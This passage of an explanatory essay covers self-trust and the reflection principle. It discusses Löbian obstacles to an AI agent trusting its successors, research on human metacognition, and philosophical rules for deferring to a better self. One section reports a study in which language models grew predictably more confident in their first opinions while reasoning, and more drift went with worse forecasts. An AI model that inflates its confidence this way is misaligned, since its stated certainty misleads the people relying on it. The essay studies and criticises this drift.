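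An agent also has this difficulty when trusting its past self. In an example from *Vingean Reflection*, an agent short of memory proves a hard statement and writes it in a notebook. When it later reads the entry, it infers that it must have proved the statement, but it can't infer that the statement is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent could act on "this is provable" as if it were "this is true", without adding the statement to its beliefs. *Vingean Reflection* reports that this solves the notebook problem in a sense, but does not let the agent approve successors.

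People don't have this trouble with their own notebooks. A mathematician who finds a theorem in her old notes will usually use it, though she might check the proof first if a lot depends on it. She treats the entry as strong evidence and does not need it to be infallible.

### Being 99% sure of oneself

The mathematician's attitude suggests replacing certainty with high confidence. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* examines how much confidence a consistent thinker can have in its own reasoning, and whether 99% would be safe where 100% is not. In its example, a machine makes decisions with a deduction engine, a program that proves mathematical statements. The machine considers saving energy by replacing the engine with a program that guesses at random. This is clearly a bad idea, but the machine can't prove in general that what its engine proves is true.

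A reader objects that the machine doesn't need such a proof, since it can deduce that random guessing would lead to bad choices. The author replies with an example in which the machine must choose between two boxes. One contains a nickel, and opening the other means death. To see that the engine is useful here, the machine has to accept that if the engine finds box A better, then box A is better. But by Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this would also prove that box A is better, whatever was in the boxes. The reader still asks why the machine can deduce consequences directly when choosing a box but not when choosing whether to keep the engine.

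*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* puts the question about 99% in terms of calibration. Take a claim A and a later time. Let S1 be the statement that the agent will then have credence p in A, and let S2 be the statement that it will have credence p in A and that A is true. The agent believes itself calibrated about A if, for every p,

Pr(S2) = p × Pr(S1).

Suppose the agent gives a 20% chance to having a credence of 0.7 in A. It should then give a 14% chance to having that credence and A being true.

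When Pr(S1) is above 0, dividing both sides by it gives Pr(A | c = p) = p, the conditional form of van Fraassen's reflection principle. So any conflict with Löb's theorem affects the reflection principle too, once the agent can do arithmetic and reason about its own beliefs. The conflict arises at p = 1, where the formula makes the agent certain that if it becomes certain of A, A is true. This has the same form as □X → X. The author thinks, but has not fully proved, that Löb's argument would then make the agent certain of A, whatever A is. The guesser relied on this case when she supposed that a complete search could raise her credence in "prime" to 1 and that she would then be right.

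The looser version lets Pr(S2) be between (p − 0.01) and (p + 0.01) times Pr(S1). In the 0.7 example, the agent's credence in S2 could be anything from 13.8% to 14.2%. At p = 1, the agent could allow a 1% chance that it will be certain of A and wrong. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* doesn't settle whether an agent can consistently believe this about itself, or whether the belief would be strong enough to make the machine keep its engine.

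In *Understanding Trust*, Demski is fairly hopeful about this approach. He accepts that Löb's theorem is a significant obstacle for agents that reason by logic alone, but cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Even if the looser version is consistent, it may not cover all we mean by trusting ourselves. Another reader of *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* points out that a person's errors can be correlated. Someone who overrates one piece of evidence for God will probably overrate the next, and may end up with evidence that seems overwhelming to her. A 1% margin on each claim does not limit how many of her claims can be wrong at once.

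### Accurate to within any margin

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can have very accurate beliefs about its own credences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a loophole in a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936, which shows that a formal language of this strength can't define truth for its own sentences. The four authors replaced truth with probability. Let P(φ) be the agent's credence in a sentence φ. In the version that *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives, for any numbers a and b,

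if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the guesser were such an agent and her credence in "prime" were 1.8%, she would be certain that her credence was between 1.7% and 1.9%. She would also be certain that it was between 1.799% and 1.801%, or in any other range with 1.8% strictly inside it. The rule does not imply that she knows her credence exactly, and for some sentences no consistent agent could know it exactly.

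*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows why with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Suppose you know exactly what your credence in this sentence is. If it is below 30%, you can see that the sentence is true, so your credence rises to 100%. If it is 30% or more, you can see that the sentence is false, so your credence drops to 0. No credence in the sentence is stable if you know exactly what it is.

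Under the 2013 rule, the only stable credence is exactly 30%. If your credence were lower, the rule would make you certain that it was below 30%, and if it were higher, the rule would make you certain that it was above 30%. At 30%, you are certain that your credence is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but you can't tell which side of 30% it is on. You think there is a 30% chance that it is slightly below and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. Since the sentence states that your credence in it is below 30%, your credence in the sentence is also 30%.

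In the comments, one of the people behind the result says he would like to make exact statements but can easily live without them. He adds that when he writes code, he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. Giving up exact statements seems a small sacrifice for avoiding the paradox.

The result gives an agent only limited grounds for trusting itself, because it concerns what the agent's credences are, not whether they are any good. An agent could know to many decimal places that its credence that a number is prime is 90% and still be very bad at judging primes. The agent also can't be confident in the general rule. It is accurate about each of its credences individually, but according to a comment on *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a later article on the result, the rule would have to be weaker before the agent could give any credence above 0 to always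 following it.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, Christiano's system also suffers from the button problem, known as the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as systems based on proof. *Vingean Reflection* adds that its author does not know whether the system overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

The proof of the 2013 result also gives the agent no way to work out its credences. It uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explicitly defines suitable credences, but calculating them requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. An ordinary computer could only make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right values, and in general it could not tell how close its latest guess was.

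No program, however clever, can calculate to any desired precision a coherent set of credences that gives 1 to everything provable from the axioms of arithmetic and 0 to everything they refute. If a program could, one could run it on any sentence until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. Ruling out 0 would show that the axioms do not refute the sentence, and ruling out 1 would show that they do not prove it. The program would then separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do.

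An agent that has to calculate its credences therefore can't make them fully coherent, whether or not it knows what they are.

### Whether trust needs a proof

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that nobody should have expected a proof of soundness. The symbols of a formal system mean nothing until someone connects them to things in the world, and whether the system's conclusions are true depends on that connection. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason perfectly from the rules it has and still be wrong about real games. Nothing inside the system can rule out such mistakes. The essay compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, that logic alone gives us no reason to expect our inferences about the world to be correct.

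According to the essay, anyone who acts on her reasoning already believes that it is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this belief, because it is about the system and is not one of the system's theorems. If the guesser believes that arithmetic is sound, she can also accept an arithmetical proof from her evening self, a friend or a machine without first proving that the source is reliable.

Demski replies in the comments that the same problem arises again for the extended system. If L is the original system and L′ is L plus the belief that L is sound, then an agent with this belief reasons in L′. It can trust a successor that uses only L. But it lacks the belief that L′ is sound, so it can't trust a successor that shares all its beliefs, and therefore can't trust itself. Adding "L is sound" to a sound system L is safe, but adding "L together with this very belief is sound" leads back to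 the problem from Löb's theorem.

The essay's author answers that a successor only has to supply valid proofs in L, whatever else it believes. Demski keeps asking what the proposed agent would do differently from those in the earlier papers, and says he can't find an answer. He later concedes that he was wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

Each side seems right about a different kind of better self. If the guesser's evening self only divides, the guesser just needs to believe that arithmetic is sound and that she divides carefully. A later self who is still estimating is harder to trust, because she may have to judge which arguments look promising or rely on a forecast of what she would think after another month. To trust her, the guesser has to trust the kind of judgment she herself is using now, and believing that arithmetic is sound isn't enough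 for that.

The essay also proposes that an agent start with less than full confidence in its reasoning, test it against the world and revise it when it fails. The guesser could try her method on twenty numbers whose factors a friend already knows. If she got nineteen right, she would have good reason to give her next answer a high credence, but no proof that it is correct.

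## What intuitions about a later verdict rest on, and how accurate they are

A good score on twenty test numbers could still mean very little. If the friend picks ordinary 300-digit numbers, the guesser can say "composite" twenty times without looking at them and have a 97% chance of a perfect score. Her answers will be reliable, but they won't help anyone find a prime. A forecast of one's own verdict can be just as uninformative if it is based on nothing relevant to the particular question.

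### Asking an imaginary self

People have to imagine their smarter selves, and the easiest way is to assume those selves share their current opinions. Suppose a mathematician is 70% confident in a conjecture. Because it seems true to her, she imagines that after a year of work she would have a proof. If she then raises her confidence to 85% because her imagined self agrees with her, she is counting her original opinion twice.

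A forecast can satisfy the reflection principle and still add nothing to what she already believes. Suppose she is 70% confident in the conjecture, and she forecasts a 70% chance of becoming certain that it is true and a 30% chance of becoming certain that it is false. Her average later credence is 70%, as the principle requires, but she got that figure by copying her present credence. If she had started at 40%, she would have copied that instead and still satisfied the principle.

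A forecast carries information if it would tend to differ if the verdict were different. This test is hard to apply to a single conjecture, which has only one correct verdict, because it is hard to say what the mathematician would have felt if arithmetic had been otherwise. But it makes sense over many conjectures. Suppose she records her forecasts for 100 conjectures that she thinks are each 70% likely to be true, and later work proves 70 of them and refutes 30. If she forecast a proof every time, her forecasts only repeated her opinion. But if she forecast a proof for 56 of the 70 true conjectures (80%) and 6 of the 30 false ones (20%), she must have been drawing on something that her stated opinion left out. The difference between those two rates determines how far a forecast should change her opinion.

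She held all 100 conjectures at the same credence, and this matters. If her credences had varied and her opinions were any good, she would have been more confident in the true conjectures than in the false ones. A forecast could then have separated the two just by copying her opinions, and she would have learned nothing from it, although a stranger could have.

### Where the information can come from

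The most obvious source of these intuitions is how similar questions turned out. Of the 90 two-digit numbers, 21 are prime, a far higher share than among 300-digit numbers, so someone who knows this will forecast differently for short and long numbers. But if she relies only on these shares, she will guess "composite" for every 300-digit number. Her credence will be sensible for the group as a whole, but she can't use it to identify the primes.

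Part of a calculation can do that, such as the guesser's search for factors below 1,000. The result depends on the number in front of her, and it is informative even when she finds no factor and has proved nothing.

Structural resemblance can also help. For example, in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked students to factor 16y² − 40yz + 25z². Someone who has factored many such expressions will notice that the first and last terms are the squares of 4y and 5z, and that 40 is twice 4 times 5. She can tell that the expression is a perfect square before she writes anything down. If the middle number were 39, the expression would lose this resemblance and could not be factored this way.

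Another of their problems shows how resemblance can mislead. Water lilies on a lake double in area every 24 hours and take 60 days to cover it. On which day do they cover half? The question looks like one about halving, which suggests day 30, but that resemblance is irrelevant to the answer, which is day 59.

People often feel that a problem can be solved, or that a claim will turn out false, without being able to say where the feeling comes from. Lauterman and Ackerman (2024), in *Initial judgment of solvability*, propose that people form such first impressions by combining what they expect of the whole set of problems with cues from the elements of each one. In two experiments, they varied what they told participants about the share of problems that had a solution, and participants gave a quick impression of every problem before trying to solve any. If they are right, the feeling is partly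 a base rate and partly a kind of resemblance. Since the person who has the feeling can't separate the two, she has to judge it by how often such feelings have been right before.

### Knowing which problems you will solve

You can predict that you will reach an answer without knowing what it will be, and neither kind of foresight makes the answer right. A student may be sure that she will finish an exam without knowing what she will write for question 6. A man who decides every evening that his morning horoscope came true can predict that verdict perfectly, but his success is not evidence that horoscopes are accurate.

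Metcalfe and Wiebe tested whether people can tell that they will reach a correct answer. They used school algebra problems and insight problems, which are puzzles, like the one about the lilies, that people tend to solve all at once or not at all. They set aside any problem that a student could solve on sight, until five unsolved problems of one kind remained. The student ranked the five by how likely she thought she was to solve them in four minutes, gave each a probability, and then tried them. She later did the same with the other kind.

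For each student, one can take every pair of problems of which she solved one and missed the other, and check whether she had ranked the solved one higher. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The shares in the last two rows follow from the average correlations that Metcalfe and Wiebe report for 48 students:

| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
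| Share they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Pairs in the right order by the student's own ranking | 70% | 54% |
| Pairs in the right order by how often the group solved each problem | 80% | 88% |

The students had some idea which algebra problems they would solve, but their predictions for insight problems were no better than chance, within the margin of error. They were overconfident about both, probably by more than the analysis showed, because it left out 21 other students who had solved nothing in at least one of the two sets.

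The last row gives the most reason to doubt intuition. The group's results were a better predictor of which problems a student would solve than her own forecasts were, even though she could draw on her knowledge of algebra and her feelings about each puzzle. (Her results made up only about 2% of the group's.) Metcalfe and Wiebe call the idea that people have special access to such information "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment". The high figure for insight problems also shows that some of them were much harder than others, so there were differences in difficulty for the students to detect.

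These feelings are more accurate when the answer is already in memory. Metcalfe found in 1986 that people who couldn't recall a fact, such as the name of the underground villains in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, could predict fairly well whether they would remember it later, but could not predict which insight problems they would solve. This fits the results for algebra, where a student usually knows the method and can see roughly how much work it will take, whereas solving an insight problem takes an idea she hasn't had yet.

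A person with an open question may not know whether it is an insight problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe admit that their criterion for insight problems was not well defined. They suggest defining these problems by how suddenly the solver feels close to the answer, but nobody can observe that until the solver has the answer.

In other experiments, people judge whether a problem has a solution at all. Lauterman and Ackerman, in *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems*, used Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing piece for the solver to supply, along with altered versions that had no solution. They asked people for a first impression of whether each matrix was solvable. People who judged a matrix solvable spent longer on it, whether or not it had a solution. These first impressions did not predict success, though some other experiments have found that first impressions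 do. In either case, a false feeling of solvability makes people waste time on problems they can't solve.

### Getting warmer

Metcalfe and Wiebe also had students mark how close they felt to the solution every 15 seconds as they worked, using a line from "cold" to "hot". These ratings rose gradually in the last minute before students solved an algebra problem, but on insight problems they rose little until students found the answer.

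In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people rated their progress every ten seconds on a ten-point scale. On 78% of the problems they solved correctly, the rating rose by no more than one point before the answer. Before a wrong answer, it tended to climb more steadily. People who felt they were getting closer were right that an answer was coming, but on these puzzles it was more likely to be wrong. Metcalfe and Wiebe caution that this growing feeling of closeness may have come from how people choose between possible answers rather than how they work towards one.

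*Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016) reported a different result for magic tricks. In the study, 51 people watched 32 short videos of tricks and tried to explain them. Their warmth ratings were about the same whether or not they said the explanation had come in a flash. Explanations that came in a flash were right more often, and people were more confident in them. But confidence was a poorer guide to whether these explanations were right, and when one was wrong, people were more likely to choose it again in a later test.

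Sudden certainty can also have a cause the solver doesn't know about. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) describe experiments in which people solved puzzles with the help of hints they had not noticed. In one, researchers showed participants the solution to an anagram without their noticing, and the participants then reported more moments of insight. Laukkonen and his coauthors suggest that the feeling itself may convince people, since they can't observe the reasoning that produced the answer. These solvers had good answers because the hints were good, but they could not have known that from how the answers felt.

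### A second opinion from the same person

The mathematician assumed in the notes that a person's stated opinion can leave out some of what she knows. Experiments on repeated guesses support this. Vul and Pashler showed in 2008 that averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy, though less than averaging many people's guesses does (recounted in Steegen et al., 2014). If her first guess had used everything she knew, averaging it with a second could not have improved it.

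Averaging helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose an event happened in 1700, and someone first guesses 1730 and then 1660. The guesses are off by 30 and 40 years, but their average, 1695, is off by only 5. The second guess can help even if it is much worse than the first. If it were 1620, which is 80 years off, the average would be 1675, which is off by 25 years and still slightly closer than the first guess.

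Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. Half the students later made a second guess without special instructions. The others had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too early or too late, and guess again. These instructions are close to asking what a better self would object to.

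When students guessed a date and then simply guessed again, averaging their two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. When they looked for mistakes in their first guess before guessing again, averaging improved accuracy by 4.1 points. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have improved accuracy by 7.1 points. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date 8% of the time for students who simply guessed again, 14% for those who looked for mistakes and 18% for pairs of different students.

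Imagining an answer again therefore adds almost nothing, as the circularity worry would lead us to expect. Looking for reasons against the first answer seems to bring out knowledge that the first answer didn't use. But the second guesses were not reliably more accurate than the first, so students would have gained little by switching to them. The benefit came from averaging the two guesses, and even then about a quarter of the students who looked for their mistakes ended up less accurate.

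Critics who reanalysed the data think the special instructions help less than reported. They argue that the measure of accuracy depends on how often people give the same answer twice, which is more common when nobody tells them to look for mistakes. With measures that avoid this problem, they found no difference between people who got the instructions and people who didn't. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) still hold that averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy, and list eight publications in support, the earliest from 1932. The evidence for averaging seems stronger than the evidence for the instructions.

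### Forecasters who change their minds too much

Participants in the guessing experiments never had to foresee their later opinions, so the experiments measure only whether people are right. But researchers can record a person's credences over time and check whether the changes were predictable. If she obeys the reflection principle, her current credence shouldn't indicate whether it will rise or fall on average.

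Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They measure a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her credence, so it is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her credence. If she updates by Bayes' theorem, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

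Suppose you are waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads. Your credence starts at 25%, so your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, your credence drops to 0 and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, your credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals your initial uncertainty.

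The general proof takes one line. When a credence changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

If q equals p on average for every value of p, the right-hand side averages zero. If it is positive on average, credences above 50% tend to fall and those below 50% tend to rise.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved about 20% more than the fall in the volunteers' uncertainty justified. A typical forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance could therefore have expected to lower that estimate somewhat later, but she should not have been able to predict such a change.

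Careless reporting could produce some of this excess movement, because random slips move a forecast without adding knowledge. But to explain the result alone, the slips would have to be very large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecaster whose real credence was 50%. The tendency was also fairly stable. Among people who made more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. A forecaster who looked at her own record could have learned that she overreacts, and allowed for it.

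A person's credences can move too much even when they are well calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who forgets all her earlier evidence and reports only what the latest piece supports. Her credences swing back and forth without ever settling, but she is still well calibrated. Well-calibrated credences can also move too little. The baseball website Fangraphs calculates each team's chance of winning as a game goes on, and its well-calibrated figures moved about 7% less than they should have. So a record of calibrated credences does not show that a person's later verdict is unpredictable, or that she has used all her evidence.

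### Predictable changes in language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, for the same kind of predictability. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value, as a credence should be under the reflection principle. The models reasoned in writing, then judged whether future events would happen, whether contested opinions from an online forum were right, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it supported the claim at each stage. Two people who rated a small sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

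The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in this rating from its starting value. A score of zero means the starting value doesn't help predict the change. With a score of 0.1, if a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, the predicted change is 0.05 higher for the first. This drift is for a single step of reasoning, so it can build up over a long answer.

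He and colleagues tested each model on each kind of question under three sets of instructions, for 54 combinations. The score was positive in 51 of them and statistically significant in 48 of those. It averaged 0.04 on future events, 0.09 on papers and 0.10 on contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a question about the future, none of the scores differed significantly from zero, though many did when the copies argued about papers.

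The models erred in the opposite direction from the human forecasters, who tended to drift back towards 50%. Noise could explain part of the human result, but not the models' error. If the judge happens to rate the start of an answer too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which pushes the score below zero. The scores may therefore understate the real drift.

On questions about the future, He and colleagues found that more drift went with worse answers. This counts against the harmless explanation that the models had good reasons for their first opinion and stated it too cautiously, because their later confidence would then be justified and more drift should go with better answers. They measured error as the average squared gap between the final probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. Combinations with a score near zero had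 errors slightly below 0.25, while those with a score around 0.04 had errors above it. They did not find a clear link for the papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. They also tested only a few models, which newer ones have since replaced, and did not systematically study models trained to reason at length.

They found the drift by observing the models from outside, and did not ask the models to forecast their own conclusions or chances of success. A model that knew about this drift could predict that it would become more confident in whatever it believed at the start. If it applied the reflection principle to that prediction, it would adopt the extra confidence immediately, without any new reason to think its initial belief was right.

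## Which better self deserves to be followed

People, like a model that drifts towards its first opinion, can sometimes foresee later opinions of their own that they should not adopt now. Van Fraassen's original reflection principle makes no exception for such opinions.

### Later selves that are worse placed

Suppose the guesser learns that tonight someone will put her in a brainwashing machine that makes people certain their number is prime. The principle requires her to be certain now if she supposes that she will be certain tonight. But the machine makes everyone certain, whatever their number, so her certainty tonight will be no evidence that her number is prime.

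Forgetting causes the same problem. This morning she chose a password that ends in the digit 4. In a year she will have forgotten it, and her credence that it ended in 4 will be about 10%. That future credence gives her no reason to doubt the digit now, while the password is on a slip of paper in front of her.

Van Fraassen named his essay after a case from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he orders during the song. He expects that he will soon think it a good idea to go to the Sirens, but he treats this forecast as a warning about his judgment rather than a reason to go.

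Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects six types of counterexample, and in some of them the later self has learned something useful. For example, a magician named Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% confident that he knows, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. The principle requires you to be certain of heads now, on the supposition that you will be certain of heads later, and this places too much trust in Persi.

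Briggs restricts the reflection principle to agents who are certain that they will revise their credences by Bayes' theorem and that everything they take as evidence will be true. Briggs proves that the principle then follows from the axioms of probability, provided that the agent knows her own credences and that the bodies of evidence she might receive are mutually exclusive.

Hardly anyone can be certain of those things, so Briggs also gives a corrected version for everybody else:

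Pr(A | c = r) = r − D.

Here c is the agent's later credence in A, and D is how far she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her later evidence will support. If Persi announces heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he is guessing correctly and a 5% chance that he is guessing wrongly, so his announcement supports a credence of 95%. Certainty would exceed that by five points, so D is five points. If you suppose that you will be certain of heads, you should be 95% confident of heads now.

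The correction can be much larger. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. In one of Briggs's versions, the drug does this by making them believe in evidence that would justify such confidence, such as God descending from the clouds to announce that they can fly. Suppose you give the real announcement a one-in-a-thousand chance, and would otherwise be 0.1% confident that you can fly. If your chance of taking LSQ is also one in a thousand, then supposing you will end up 99% confident, you should now be about 50% confident that you can fly. If your chance of taking it is one in ten, that falls to about 1%.

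Briggs acknowledges that the corrected version is just a consequence of the probability axioms. She compares it to Bayes' theorem, which is useful because it breaks a hard calculation into easier ones. The agent still has to find D, which the formula defines by her present view of what each piece of evidence would support. This is awkward when the later self's advantage is better reasoning. Suppose the guesser now thinks that a failed search for factors up to a million would make her number 50% likely to be prime. Her evening self works out that the right figure is 3.6%. By the guesser's present standard, that is 46.4 points too low, so the formula moves the answer back to 50%.

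Briggs discusses a related case, in which an agnostic is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. He expects that studying there would make him 90% confident that God exists. Briggs says he can ignore this forecast if the university would merely ruin his standards, but should follow it if his studies would show him a kind of evidence he had been missing. Her repair cannot accommodate an education that gave him good reason to question Bayesian updating itself, so it works better for a later self who has more evidence than for one who has learned to reason better.

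Someone who breaks the original principle can still lose money to a bookmaker who knows her plans, but Briggs argues that this loss does not show that her credences are incoherent. Believing both a claim and its negation guarantees being wrong about something, whereas a person who suspects that somebody will slip her LSQ may be right, even though the bookmaker profits from her suspicion. Briggs calls this self-doubt and sees nothing wrong with it when there are grounds for it.

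### When a coin decides the verdict

A later self can also be sincere, careful and sure of her proof, and still reach a conclusion that is no evidence about the right answer. In an example from Schoenfield's *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* (2023), one fair coin determines whether the premises of a logic problem imply H or not-H. A second coin determines whether you come up with an apparent proof of H or of not-H. You will get the same answer however often you check your work.

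You can foresee that you will be convinced, but your later conviction has nothing to do with the premises. Schoenfield says that a person regards a belief as arbitrarily formed when, by her own lights,

Pr(I will believe H | H) = Pr(I will believe H | not-H),

and likewise for believing not-H. The mathematician who forecast a proof for every conjecture failed the same test. Here the average of your possible later credences is 50%, which matches your credence now, so the averaging rule doesn't detect the problem. The conditional form does, because on the supposition that you will be certain of H, you should still be at 50%. In Briggs's terms, D is half the scale.

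Most people would rather stay at 50% than adopt a belief by coin flip. Schoenfield points out that this preference needs explaining, because an arbitrary belief has an even chance of being true, and many people would accept an even chance of winning or losing ten dollars. Her explanation depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose the coin will move your credence to 80% or 20%, regardless of the truth. If the penalty for error is the distance from the truth, your average penalty is 0.5 whether you stay or move. If the penalty is the square of the distance, it is 0.25 if you stay and 0.34 on average if you move.

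Schoenfield thinks people care about accuracy in a way that resembles the squared penalty, under which every credence looks best to the person who holds it. One of her reasons is that beliefs guide choices we can't foresee. Suppose you are 50% confident that a post office half a mile away is still open. If you have to mail a job application this afternoon, you should drive to one you know is open. If you have three weeks to send a wedding present, you can walk over and look. If your confidence randomly jumped to 80%, you might miss the job deadline, so you would rather your later self keep the credence you have now.

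She is mainly concerned with religious, moral and political beliefs, which people tend to share with their parents and friends. Someone who expects ten years in a new city to change her politics should ask whether the city would have changed them the same way if the opposite views had been right.

### Whether it has to be a self

None of these tests depends on whose verdict is being tested. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden concludes that a later self has no special authority. If you expect to be rational tomorrow and to have all your present evidence and more, you should follow tomorrow's opinion, and you should follow a meteorologist's opinion about rain for the same reasons. Sometimes you should also follow your own past opinion. For example, if you learn that ten years ago you believed you were eating cereal, you should now believe that you were.

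Hedden supports this with a story about teleportation. A machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Before she steps in, somebody tells her what each copy will believe about the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Philosophers disagree about whether she will survive as either copy, both or neither. It would be strange if she had to settle that question before deciding how much to trust their opinions on physics.

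Hedden therefore replaces the reflection principle with a rule of expert deference. An expert is anyone you believe has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. On the supposition that an expert has credence n in a claim, you should have credence n too. Hedden argues that this rule cannot give contradictory advice, as it could if you were certain that one expert put the chance of rain at 50% and another put it at 75%. Experts know everything you know, so each would know the other's figure, know that the other knew, and so on. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities and share knowledge of this kind cannot disagree. Hedden assumes that rational people start from the same probabilities, which many philosophers doubt.

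He also rejects the betting argument for reflection, because two strangers could make bets that together lose money, and nobody would call either of them irrational. This objection is less persuasive when applied to one person's earlier and later selves, because they usually share the same money.

Hedden seems right about authority, although your later self will often be the most convenient expert. She usually remembers most of what you know, including things you could not easily explain to a stranger, but she loses that advantage if she forgets them.

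### An ideal self that is unsure of itself

An ideal self doesn't forget, take drugs or reason badly, so deferring to it should be safe. In 2010 Christensen proposed a rule for this, called Rational Reflection. If P\*(A) is the credence in A that would be ideally rational in one's situation, then

Pr(A | P\*(A) = x) = x.

Rational Reflection fails when the ideal self is unsure that its own credences are ideal. Suppose a collector is 50% confident that an old letter is genuine, and she can't tell whether the handwriting counts for or against that, or how strongly. Suppose also that the ideal credence in "genuine" is 80% if the letter is genuine and 20% if it is a forgery. Her ideal self, studying the same handwriting, can't be certain which credence is ideal, since anyone who knew that would also know whether the letter was genuine. Under Rational Reflection, if the ideal credence is 80%,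 the collector's should be 80% too. But the ideal credence is 80% only if the letter is genuine, so on that supposition she should be certain that it is.

The philosopher Adam Elga amended the rule to allow for this. On his version, the collector should adopt the credence her ideal self would have after learning that it was ideal, rather than the credence it has now. An ideal self that was 80% confident and learned it was ideal would become certain that the letter was genuine, which is the right answer.

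Elga's amendment is too permissive, however, as a case that Hedden takes from Timothy Williamson shows. It can be told with three cups. A coin is equally likely to be under any of them, and you are about to learn something about where it is:

| Coin is under | What you will learn | Later credence in "not under the middle cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Left cup | It is not under the right cup | 1/2 |
| Right cup | It is not under the left cup | 1/2 |
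| Middle cup | It is under the middle cup | 0 |

Your later self draws the right conclusion from what she has learned, but she doesn't notice that she has learned nothing else. If she realized that she had learned only "not the right cup", she could infer that the coin was under the left one. Your credence in "not under the middle cup" is 2/3 now but is sure to drop to 1/2 or 0. This violates even van Fraassen's weak rule that a present credence should lie within the range of possible later ones.

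Elga's rule allows you to follow this later self. If you suppose that she will be in the state produced by the left cup, you are certain that the coin is under that cup, and she would be certain too if she learned which state she was in. But you shouldn't let her make your decisions, because she would in every case sell for 55 cents a ticket that is worth 67 cents to you, one that pays $1 if the coin is not under the middle cup.

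Kevin Dorst and his co-authors, in *Deference Done Better*, propose a condition between the two rules, which they call total trust. Let X be any quantity, E[X] your expectation of it and E\*[X] the ideal self's. You totally trust the ideal self if, for every X and every threshold t,

E[X | E\*[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

If you suppose that your ideal self's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too. They show that you meet this condition exactly when you would be content to let the ideal self make any decision for you according to your own values. The later self in the cups example fails this test, because you know she will be at least 50% confident that the coin is under the middle cup, yet your own confidence stays at 1/3.

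The collector's ideal self passes, because at any price she does at least as well on average by letting it choose. Suppose the letter is worth $100 if genuine and nothing if forged, and the seller wants $60. At 50% credence that it is genuine, she would refuse. Her ideal self is equally likely to have a credence of 80%, and buy, or 20%, and refuse. When it buys, she gains $20 on average, so letting it decide gains her $10 on average overall. At $90 she and her ideal self would both refuse, whichever credence it had, and at $10 they would both buy.

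Total trust also shows that averaging the ideal self's possible verdicts can go wrong. Suppose the collector is 40% confident that the letter is genuine. Clifton's rule, Ideal Reflection, requires her credence to match her expectation of the ideal self's credence. That expectation is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%, or 44%, so she must raise her credence. But if she raised it to 44%, the expectation would become 46.4%, and the two match only at 50%. The rule therefore requires 50% whatever her grounds for 40% were, yet at 40% she can already trust the ideal self with any decision. This problem doesn't arise for the 300-digit number, because the ideal self is certain of the answer and knows that it is. It may arise for questions about history, people or politics, where it is hard to tell even what the evidence supports.

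### Evidence an ideal self cannot share

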